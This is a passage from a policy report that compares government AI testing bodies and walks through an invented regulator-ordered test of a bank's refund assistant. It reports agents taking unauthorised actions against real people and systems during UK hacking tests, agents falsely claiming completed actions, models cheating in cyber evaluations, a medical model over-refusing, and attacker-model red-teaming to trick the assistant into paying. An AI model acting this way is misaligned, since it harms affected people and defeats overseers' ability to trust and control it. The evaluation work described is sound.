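The total budget of the facilities for companies is almost 150 times the pilot's. A fairer comparison counts only EU money per year, which gives a ratio of about 29 to 1. This is still imperfect, because the pilot was meant to plan a service, while the facilities for companies have to run test sites such as hospitals and farms. The gap does show that the EU can pay for large-scale AI testing.

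The Commission could save money by reusing some of this equipment and expertise, and the call for the pilot encouraged cooperation with the facilities. But the Commission couldn't simply turn one of them into a testing structure for authorities if the rule against working for companies applies. A laboratory that had helped a company improve a medical device would also find it awkward to tell a regulator later that the device was unsafe. The services for companies and authorities could share software and test sites but employ different people to run the tests and sign the reports.

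### Testing the largest platforms

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency is probably the closest thing the EU has to a working public testing facility for AI. The European Commission opened it in Seville in 2023 as part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Its specialists help enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. They study the algorithms that the largest platforms and search engines use, for example, to recommend videos or rank search results.

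The centre therefore examines products as people use them, on behalf of a regulator. But it covers only a small number of very large services, and it looks for the risks listed in the Digital Services Act, such as the spread of illegal content. It doesn't check, for example, whether a bank's credit-scoring system meets the AI Act. The centre belongs to the Commission, so the Commission might be able to appoint it or another part of the Joint Research Centre directly as a testing structure, as the procedure for other products allows.

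The Digital Omnibus brings the AI Act and the Digital Services Act closer together, since the AI Office now supervises AI built into the largest platforms. But the Commission can use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If specialists enforcing the Digital Services Act found a fault in a platform's chatbot, the AI Office might have to obtain the evidence again under the AI Act. A shared laboratory would still save money on staff and tools, but it might have to repeat some tests.

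The EU may set up another testing service as part of its cybersecurity policy. On 7 July 2026, the Commission adopted an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that includes testing requirements and calls for AI evaluation at EU level, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirements in action plan on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2026). If the service tested only models, national authorities would still need product tests. An action plan doesn't oblige companies to submit their products, so the service would need either their cooperation or the powers that authorities have under other laws.

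## What do public testing bodies in other countries do for regulators?

Authorities in the EU have legal powers over companies but no shared laboratory to test the companies' products. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain have expert staff but can mostly test only what developers agree to show them. How useful a public testing body would be to a regulator depends on whether it tests models or products, whom it works for, whether it can demand access, and what happens after a bad result.

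### The American centre for frontier models

CAISI tests AI models under agreements with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover assessments both before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can also run the tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

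The results go mainly to the developers and the national security agencies. CAISI's mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among its partners, but no regulator of banks, medicines or consumer products. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a Danish authority investigating an American chatbot could hardly ask it for a neutral test.

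CAISI can't compel a developer to take part. A June 2026 presidential order invited developers to give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. It gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CAISI also has a role in the White House's testing framework, which the administration had still not published in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. If CAISI finds a dangerous ability in an American model, the developer decides what to do about it.

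It doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download. It examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and concluded that the model underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, Nextgov/FCW reports. It has also assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in June 2026. The only penalty in such cases is bad publicity, though that may put off buyers.

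CAISI would also struggle to take on work for regulators. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In April 2026 it hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also run CAISI. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

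CAISI still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft advice about measuring "uplift", roughly how much AI helps a person do something they couldn't easily do without it. This could help other laboratories design tests, but a regulator with a suspect product needs test results for that product.

The White House's involvement in CAISI began around April, when the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters. The three senior officials due to move to the White House will report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some argue that closer ties might bring CAISI more prominence and money, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

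Under an accord between the White House and the leading AI developers, the developers have until 31 December to hire private, external safety auditors. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors will monitor models, and the companies under audit will hire them, so the accord does not give regulators an independent test of a product.

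### New York's university centre

New York State has put its testing centre, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University. The state gave the centre $25 million on top of a $30 million donation, according to SUNY (2026), the state university system. The total equals five and a half years of CAISI's budget, although the money isn't only for testing.

More than 80 researchers will test advanced AI systems and developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will control risks. They will use Empire AI, the state's shared computing centre for researchers, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. They plan to study questions including whether people can manipulate the systems and whether the systems can compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center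 for AI Responsibility and Research*. These questions also matter for a bank's AI assistant, but the governor's office says the centre will study frontier systems.

A university has no power of its own to demand a company's model or punish the company for a bad result, so that power would have to come from a state agency. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) notes that the Binghamton centre launched two months before new state rules on AI safety and transparency. If the officials who enforce those rules sent it cases, the centre would become something close to a public testing facility, at least for models. It would then need a steady income for that work, since more than half of its founding money came from donors.

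### What the bills before Congress would add

Three proposals in Congress would give American testing the legal force it lacks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

The three proposals differ over who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would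 set no binding federal safety standards. Under either act, the government would need to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient tester.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A court might then need to decide whether the fault lay in the model or in what a product maker had added, and tests of both could help. Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as the draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the draft became law, which would be mid-2028 even if that happened in January 2027.

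All three proposals concern advanced models. They would give a bank regulator more information about the model inside an assistant and could keep a dangerous model from reaching the bank, but someone else would still have to test the assistant itself.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models and agents that it builds on them. It has much more money than CAISI. On 8 July 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give the institute access to their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). They do so voluntarily.

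Five days later, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a report on the limits of this arrangement. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the report praised the UK testing institute's technical capacity as world-class but found its work disconnected from regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. For example, if the testing institute found that a popular model readily helped people write fraudulent loan applications, it couldn't stop banks from using that model.

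In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government's testers to work with sector regulators. It now wants a dedicated AI regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it finds harm.

With voluntary access, developers who trust the institute may show it unfinished models, lend it their engineers and explain odd results, whereas developers under a legal order might do only what the order requires. This advantage matters much less for a product already on sale, because a laboratory needs little goodwill to test an assistant that any customer can use, and if the company won't provide its logs or its instructions to the model, voluntary cooperation has already failed.

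The government has not committed to a statutory scheme. Narayan defended the voluntary system but said that legislation could eventually become part of the government's approach. The question of whether to legislate became more urgent later in July, when the institute was testing the hacking abilities of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not authorised, some of which involved real people and systems.

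For these tests, the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the results don't show how often a customer's version would behave this way. As eWeek points out, any British law would have to state whether it covered only the base model or also the agent, with its tools, network access and permissions. A law that covered only the model would give Britain's sector regulators little help with products.

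### A regulator's own service

The Financial Conduct Authority, itself a regulator, runs AI Live Testing for AI products. Its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) describes a scheme for firms that have finished developing a product and are ready to try it on real customers.

For example, a firm that wanted to release an AI system for loan decisions would first test it, then apply to the FCA with the results and a monitoring plan. The FCA chooses among the applicants, partly by how much each product might help consumers or the economy. A successful firm runs its product in a controlled part of the live market, monitors it closely and shares the data with the FCA. In return, the FCA gives the firm technical and regulatory advice, and can also give it individual guidance or waive or modify a rule. Under the proposal, groups of firms would take part for about six months each.

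When a firm joins the scheme, it agrees to share its test documents. The firm does much of the measuring itself, and the scheme doesn't audit or certify products. If the product does badly, the firm is expected to correct it with the FCA's help. The FCA keeps its ordinary powers over the firm, so a serious problem could still lead to enforcement.

Because firms volunteer and must show good test results to get in, the FCA is likely to see the better-prepared ones. A lender that had barely tested its system would fail the entry requirements, and one that knew of a fault would have little reason to apply. The FCA can therefore learn a lot from the scheme about how careful firms test AI, but not how common bad products are.

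The proposal could still be valuable to a future laboratory. It lists questions that the FCA wanted to work through with firms, including which measurements show that a model is robust enough, how much bias is acceptable for a particular use and how a product might affect vulnerable customers. Anyone building a sector benchmark for finance would need to answer the same questions.

The first participants, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, began in late 2025. The FCA said it would publish interim and final findings where appropriate, subject to confidentiality. The main results published so far are the examples of good and poor practice in its 2026 paper. Other firms can learn from these examples, but the examples do not replace error rates that an outsider could compare or check.

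### France's shared experts

Since 2020, French regulators have shared a technical service called PEReN, the government's centre of expertise for digital regulation. Its data scientists build tools and run analyses for several authorities, including the competition authority, the data protection authority and the media regulator. An authority that suspects an online platform of ranking its own goods above a rival's can ask PEReN to help measure this, then use the findings in its investigation. The authority, not PEReN, has the power to fine the platform.

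A public testing facility would need this division of labour. However, PEReN works mainly on online platforms, and much of its work is analysis and software development rather than repeated tests of AI products against a pass mark. It is also small, with a few dozen staff at most.

LNE, the national testing laboratory, has the experience that PEReN lacks. It has evaluated AI products for well over a decade, including speech recognition, robots and medical devices. It is publicly owned but sells tests and certificates to companies, and it normally gets access to a product because the company is its customer. This commercial work could prevent its designation under Article 84 if the rule against working for companies applies.

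In January 2025, the French government joined LNE and PEReN with Inria, the national computer science institute, and ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, in a network called INESIA. Its tasks include studying risks to national security, evaluating how well AI models work and supporting those who implement AI regulation. INESIA coordinates existing bodies and has no separate legal status, so it adds no power to demand access. An authority with that power could still obtain a product, have LNE test it and ask PEReN to help interpret the data. France therefore has most of the parts of a public testing facility but has not yet made them into a regular service that any regulator can order tests from.

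### Australia and Singapore

Australia set up its AI Safety Institute partly to help regulators. The government announced the institute in November 2025, placed it in the industry department and gave it about A$30 million. It is meant to study the capabilities of new models and the harms that AI causes in use. It is also meant to advise the regulators that apply existing laws on consumer protection, privacy and product safety. It can't order a company to provide a product or fix one. Its usefulness to those regulators will depend on whether it tests particular products for them or mainly gives general advice.

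Singapore's assurance sandbox tests products for companies rather than for regulators. In a 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the government's digital regulator, paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested finished applications in fields such as health care and finance, and the foundation published what they had learned. The sandbox that followed works similarly. A company volunteers, a private tester examines its application, and the company can fix any problems the tester finds.

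Singapore is a good source of methods for testing products. For instance, testers there had to decide what counts as an error in a particular company's summaries of medical records, which they could not learn from a general benchmark. But the company helps decide what to test, and a regulator investigating a complaint against it could not leave that choice to it.

### China's compulsory question banks

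China requires some generative AI services to pass testing before they may operate. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explains how to do the assessment. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content the state forbids, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. It then tests the service on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the replies must be acceptable. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 follows much the same approach.

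The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its service should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on at least 300 questions from each bank, the service must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. A service like the medical model that refused nearly all harmless orders to a hospital robot would exceed the 5% limit.

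The provider sends its results and question bank to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the application goes to the national office. A service that fails can't launch until the provider fixes it. None of the other arrangements described here combines compulsory access, a written pass mark and a clear consequence for failing.

The Chinese procedure has weaknesses even apart from its political purpose. Providers write many of the questions, so they can tune their services to pass, and the regulator's own tests have to make up for that. Much of the test covers what the state allows people to say, so passing is little evidence that a bank's assistant gives correct advice on refunds.

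China also has lighter requirements for products built on an approved model. A company that only connects its application to such a model usually just has to register with the local office. This avoids testing the same model thousands of times, but it assumes that the product is as safe as the model. The studies of tools, added instructions and human users suggest that this assumption is often wrong.

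### Laboratories without powers, and powers without laboratories

Governments have found it easier to build the capacity to observe models than to impose duties on the companies that make them, and a wider survey shows the same pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that influence how AI is used but have no frontier developer of their own. It looks at rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

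Companies that use AI, such as platforms and supervised firms, do face binding duties, usually from regulators that already oversaw them for other reasons. A bank supervisor can demand answers from a bank about its AI assistant but may have nobody able to test it. The government's AI institute can test very capable models but has no power over the bank. A product testing facility could combine the supervisor's authority with the ability to test. This would require no new powers over developers abroad, because the bank is a local company with a local supervisor.

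The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose work the survey discusses, draws the related conclusion that countries without frontier developers can do little to constrain those developers and should concentrate on how AI is used at home. According to the survey, however, some dangers arise when a developer trains a model and then pass into every product built on it. Both points can be right, since a national product laboratory could catch a misleading refund assistant but couldn't remove a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

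The survey covers only July 2026, so it can't show how fast laboratories and legal duties are growing. It also looks only at rules relevant to general-purpose AI, so it may leave out a country's strong product safety laws. Even so, its main finding matches the American, British and Australian cases closely.

The table compares the existing arrangements from the point of view of a regulator that wants a product tested.

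| Body or scheme | Tests | Mainly for | Power to demand access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, US | Models | Developers and security agencies | None | Developer decides; CAISI may publish |
| New York centre | Frontier systems | Research and the public | None of its own | Findings only |
| AI Security Institute, UK | Models and test agents | Central government | None | Developer decides |
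| AI Live Testing, UK | Products | The FCA and volunteer firms | Firms agree on joining | Firm corrects it; FCA keeps its usual powers |
| PEReN, France | Mainly online platforms | Regulators | Mostly through the regulator | Regulator can act |
| LNE, France | Products | Mostly companies | By contract | Company may lose a certificate |
| INESIA, France | Models and systems | Government | None of its own | Members report findings |
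| AI Safety Institute, Australia | Models and AI in use | Government and regulators | None | Regulator may act under existing law |
| Assurance sandbox, Singapore | Products | Companies | Companies volunteer | Company corrects it |
| Filing procedure, China | Public AI services | The internet regulator | Yes, as a condition of launch | Service can't launch |

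## How would a test run from a regulator's request to the report?

No public laboratory is known to have published a full account of testing a commercial chatbot for a regulator, so this example is invented. Over two months, 40 customers of a bank complain to its regulator. They say that the assistant in the bank's app promised to refund their overdraft fees and that staff later refused. The bank's policy allows refunds only for fees it charged by mistake, and only within 90 days. The assistant runs on a fine-tuned model, searches the bank's documents and can pay refunds through a tool. The regulator asks a public testing facility to find out whether the assistant is at fault.

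The facility's procedure draws on three sources. The July 2026 guide from Singapore AISI gives advice on testing whole AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software for organising tests in regulatory sandboxes. All three are meant for organisations that want their systems tested, so the procedure adds steps for dealing with a reluctant bank.

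The closest real test is probably one of Singapore Airlines' search assistant, which also retrieves documents. The testing firm Resaro ran it with the airline and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*. The airline took part as a partner and was not suspected of wrongdoing.

### Turning a suspicion into a question

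TEVV-Athlon has four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) explains that an organisation settles its objectives before it decides what to measure. The supervisor therefore has to turn 40 complaints into something the facility can count. It asks the facility to measure the share of refund conversations in which the assistant, as customers used it on 5 October, promises a refund that the bank's policy doesn't allow. It also asks whether the assistant ever pays such a refund.

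The legal basis affects the test. The AI Act has few rules for an ordinary customer-service assistant, so the supervisor relies on consumer law. If the law forbids misleading the average customer, the facility needs to test the assistant with questions that average customers ask. If the law requires the bank to honour its assistant's promises, a single documented promise may be enough to help the customer who received it.

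Lawyers also have to define what counts as a promise. "You'll have the money by Friday" counts, "I'll pass this on to a colleague" doesn't, and "We normally refund that fee" is ambiguous. The facility and the supervisor agree on how to classify about 20 such examples before the test, because anyone writing the definition afterwards could adjust it to fit the results.

A question such as "Is the assistant safe?" would produce a long list of scores but no decision. Before spending any money, the supervisor can check whether the result would affect its decision by writing down what it would do if the failure rate were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. It doesn't need the test if it would do the same thing in all three cases.

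### Obtaining the product that customers use

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to use a system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. So the facility's staff open ordinary accounts at the bank and ask the assistant in the app 50 questions based on the complaints. For the longer tests, the supervisor orders the bank to supply a copy of the assistant, because asking the live one thousands of questions could trigger real payments or fraud alarms.

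The bank might supply a copy of its assistant with stricter filters than the version its customers use, by accident or on purpose. To check, the facility asks the copy the same 50 questions it asked the assistant in the app. Suppose the assistant in the app makes 12 forbidden promises and the copy makes two. If the two versions behaved alike, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the facility would ask the bank to explain the difference before continuing.

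New accounts can also produce misleading results because they have no history. If the assistant uses past conversations, a customer who once received a refund may get a different answer than a new customer would. The facility therefore needs some test accounts with realistic histories.

### Fixing the version

The facility records everything that could change the assistant's replies: the fine-tuned model, the bank's instructions, the documents, the filters, the tool's permissions and the setting that controls how much the replies vary. For each file, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the facility can record only the model's name, its version number and the date, and the supplier could change the model during the test.

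The facility asks the same 20 questions every morning to check whether the product has changed. One different answer is weak evidence of a change, because answers vary even when the product stays the same. But if half the answers change overnight, the product has probably changed, and the facility shouldn't combine the results from before and after.

The Configurator has a form for describing the system under test. A language model turns the answers into an "AI System Card", a standard profile that people use to choose the tests. Buscemi and colleagues found that the model sometimes named the wrong sector or left out groups of people the system affects. The user can correct the card, and a facility should insist that they do, because a mistake could lead it to choose the wrong tests.

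The Configurator can also show if someone later alters the results. It stores log entries in a database that combines their hashes into a single code. If the facility gives that code to the bank and the supervisor, anyone can later check that no entry has changed. So far this covers only two of the Configurator's components, and its pilot produced no such logs.

### Rebuilding the refund tool

The copy must not touch real accounts, and the facility should watch for any traffic leaving the copy. Unusual data transfers alerted the UK AI Security Institute to its agents' unauthorised actions in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*.

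The facility therefore builds an imitation refund tool and fills it with invented customers. The imitation has to behave like the original. If the real tool rejects refunds above €100 and the imitation accepts them, the test will show payments that the bank would have blocked. To check this, the facility takes several hundred past refund requests from the bank's records, with the names removed, and sends them through the imitation. If the imitation's decision on any request differs from the real tool's, the imitation has a fault.

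Real tools also break down. Singapore AISI lists tools that become unavailable or return garbled output among the risks to test for, and warns that an agent may claim to have done something it hasn't. So the facility switches the imitation tool off for some conversations. If the assistant then tells a customer that the refund is on its way, it has made a false promise that a test with a working tool would not have caught.

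### Drawing the test cases

The facility needs two sets of cases. One is a random sample of 300 refund conversations from September, at most one per customer, to estimate how often customers receive forbidden promises. The other is a set of 60 cases built around the complaints, to find out what triggers the fault. Under NIST's framework, these could be two "Events" that produce data on the same "Block", which is what the test is meant to measure. The facility reports their results separately.

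The facility, not the bank, should draw the sample, because the bank might leave out conversations that it passed to staff, which are probably the difficult ones. The facility can compare the number of conversations on the bank's list with the app's usage figures and check that the 40 complainants' September conversations are on the list.

Old conversations are hard to replay because, if the assistant's first reply differs from the original, the customer's recorded answer may no longer make sense. A simulated customer could respond instead, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients behaved unlike real ones. The facility therefore supplies each conversation up to the customer's last message before the assistant dealt with the refund, and tests only the next reply.

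The size of the sample determines how much the facility can conclude. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to discover a common fault but not to rule out a fairly rare one. As in the earlier example of 300 questions without an error, a clean result in 300 independent cases puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. For n cases, the limit is the rate p that solves this equation:

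(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 50 cases, p is 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates p, so ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

If three of the 300 cases fail, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be well above or below that. Statisticians often use Wilson's formula to calculate the range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

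Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, the range runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. The upper end is more than eight times the lower one, so a supervisor who hears only "1%" will think the measurement is much more precise than it is.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Singapore AISI suggests enlarging a small set of good examples by making variations of them, which saves work. But if the facility wrote ten versions of each of 30 questions, an assistant that failed on one version of a question would probably fail on others, and the facility might learn little more from the 300 cases than from 30.

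### Running each case more than once

The same question can get a different reply each time, so the facility runs each of the 300 cases five times. Suppose 15 of the 1,500 replies contain a forbidden promise, and all 15 come from the same three cases failing in every run. The range from Wilson's formula is still 0.3% to 2.9%, based on three failures in 300 cases, because the extra runs add no information about how many customers' questions cause trouble. Using 15 failures out of 1,500 would give a range of 0.6% to 1.6%, which is too narrow.

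Statisticians measure how alike the runs of one case are with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different cases and 1 if they always agree, and most results fall in between. With m runs per case, dividing the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

| Correlation between runs of a case | Equivalent independent cases | 95% range for a measured rate of 1% |
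|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.3% to 2.9% |

If the facility only wanted to know the failure rate, it would do better to run 1,500 different cases once each. Repeated runs help find faults that come and go. If the assistant fails on a particular question one time in five, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time, and five runs will miss it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Repetition also helps in a dispute, because the facility can tell the bank whether a failure happens every time or only occasionally.

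The facility should count a forbidden promise even if it appears in only one run, because a real customer sees only one reply and may act on it. Researchers who measure ability, by contrast, often discount a single success. To rule out luck, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran each task five times under each set of conditions and counted it as within a model's ability only if at least two runs succeeded.

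### How much computing to allow

Laboratories usually limit how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, a system may use on each task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that tight limits can make AI agents look less capable than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow cybersecurity tests were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured in hours of skilled human work. The institute also cautioned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

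The effect depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues, who did the research behind the briefing, compared the limits evaluators typically use with much higher ones.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
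| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The models could also submit many answers, and in half the runs they learned whether each one was right, information that users can't usually give them. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their typical limits were already high.

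Of these benchmarks, HealthBench is the most like a conversation with a bank's assistant, so a higher limit would probably change the assistant's replies very little. The facility should still use the bank's own limit, because an assistant with more reasoning time would be a different product from the one customers use.

The warning applies more when the facility tries to trick the assistant into paying. The facility can use a second language model as the attacker, which IMDA describes as sending a message, scoring the reply and refining its next attempt. The testing firm Prism Eval used this method on the customer-service chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport. An attack that fails in ten attempts might succeed within a thousand, and a fraudster who sees whether the money arrives can learn from each failure. The facility should therefore report how often the attacks worked within 10, 100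 and 1,000 attempts.

The 300 ordinary cases are cheap to run. If each reply uses 10,000 tokens, all 1,500 replies use 15 million. By comparison, no model the institute tested completed "The Last Ones", its simulated network attack, with a token limit below 30 million. The facility spends most of its money on people, especially those who score the replies.

### Scoring the replies

Singapore AISI recommends combining fixed rules, language models and human experts. Rules are best when the answer is clear-cut. A short program can check every payment made with the imitation tool against the bank's policy and list any violations. It can also find replies in which the assistant claimed to have paid but never used the tool.

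Rules are poor at recognising promises because there are too many ways to word one. A language model acting as a judge can read all 1,500 replies within minutes, but IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent and may, for example, score longer answers higher. Even a fairly good judge can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose 15 of the replies contain a forbidden promise, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,485. It would flag about 43 replies, 30 of them harmless, and the measured failure rate would be 2.9% instead of 1%.

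Experts can remove the false alarms by reading the 43 flagged replies. Finding the promises that the judge missed is harder. If the experts read a random 200 of the remaining replies and found nothing, there could still be about 20 forbidden promises among the unread replies, which is more than the judge found.

For a test of this size, the experts should read all 1,500 replies. At two minutes each, that takes 50 hours, or 100 with a second reader. The two readers work separately and don't see the judge model's scores, and a third settles their disagreements. If they disagree often, the definition of a promise is probably too vague, and the facility has to go back to the supervisor before it can report a rate. With experts reading every reply, the judge model is useful mainly as an extra check and for the thousands of replies from the simulated attacks, which are too many for people to read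 in full.

### Finding the cause in the logs

In this example, the experts find 15 forbidden promises from three test cases that failed in all five runs. The facility then examines the logs, which record what the assistant searched for, what it found and what it did with the tool.

In two of the cases, the search component had retrieved last year's fee brochure, which offered a refund of a customer's first overdraft fee. In the third, the assistant found the current policy, which mentioned no such refund, but still promised one to a student who asked.

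IMDA describes testing a suspected component either on its own or by removing it and observing what changes. The facility removes the old brochure from the copy, and the assistant then answers the first two cases correctly. For the third, the facility replaces the fine-tuned model with the original, and the assistant no longer makes the promise. The bank had fine-tuned the model on old conversations in which staff often refunded students' fees, so the model may have learned the habit from them.

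Logs can also show the facility's own mistakes. If every failure happened on one afternoon when the search component was returning nothing, the copy was broken and those runs don't count. The facility should read logs from successful runs too, because a system can get a good result in the wrong way. UK AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

### The bank's reply

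The bank should be able to challenge the findings before they become final. The EU's 2019 market surveillance law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. The facility sends the bank the three failed conversations, the record of the version tested and an explanation of the scoring. It withholds the other cases so that the bank can't tune its assistant to them.

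The bank objects to the student's case. An internal rule, which the bank had failed to supply, lets it refund students one overdraft fee a year. The promise was therefore allowed, and the facility removes the case from the failures. That leaves two failures in 300, or 0.7%, with a range of 0.2% to 2.4%. But the assistant never consulted the internal rule. IMDA notes that a correct answer can hide this kind of fault, and this one would show as soon as the bank changed its rule for students. The facility mentions the fault in the report but doesn't count it as a failure.

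People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what they mean, as technical, legal and subject experts did over the results in the Configurator's pilot. The software lets them attach comments to the results and includes those comments in the report. A facility could handle the bank's objections in the same way and record each change to the draft with the reason for it. If the wording became milder with no recorded reason, a later reader could suspect that the bank had applied pressure.

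### The report

The main finding might read: "In the version of 5 October, the assistant made forbidden promises in 2 of 300 randomly chosen refund conversations. The true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.4%. Both failures came from an out-of-date brochure." If the bank has 20,000 refund conversations a month, that range means roughly 40 to 480 forbidden promises a month. The report gives the results of the 60 complaint cases and the simulated attacks separately.

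The report should also list what the facility didn't test. Buscemi and colleagues warn that a provider who helps choose the tests can make its product look good by leaving some out. The Configurator records the choice and prints it in the report so that an authority can see the gaps, but Buscemi and colleagues don't settle who should make the final choice. In an investigation, the facility should choose the tests and consult the bank only on facts, because the supervisor asked the question and the bank has an interest in the result.

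The Configurator can also produce separate versions of the report for the public, the provider and the regulator from the same results. A short public version could leave out the range and the date. If a newspaper then reports that the assistant is "99.3% accurate", it applies a finding about refund promises in one version of the assistant to everything the assistant does.

### What accreditation would add

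The bank might accept every fact in the report and still ask why anyone should trust the facility. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard CHAI drew on for its health laboratories, is partly meant to answer that. The laboratory has to show that it is impartial, prove that any method it invented works, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and compare them with other laboratories' results where it can. For AI, two facilities could test the same frozen copy of an assistant. If their failure rates differed greatly, at least one facility would have a problem.

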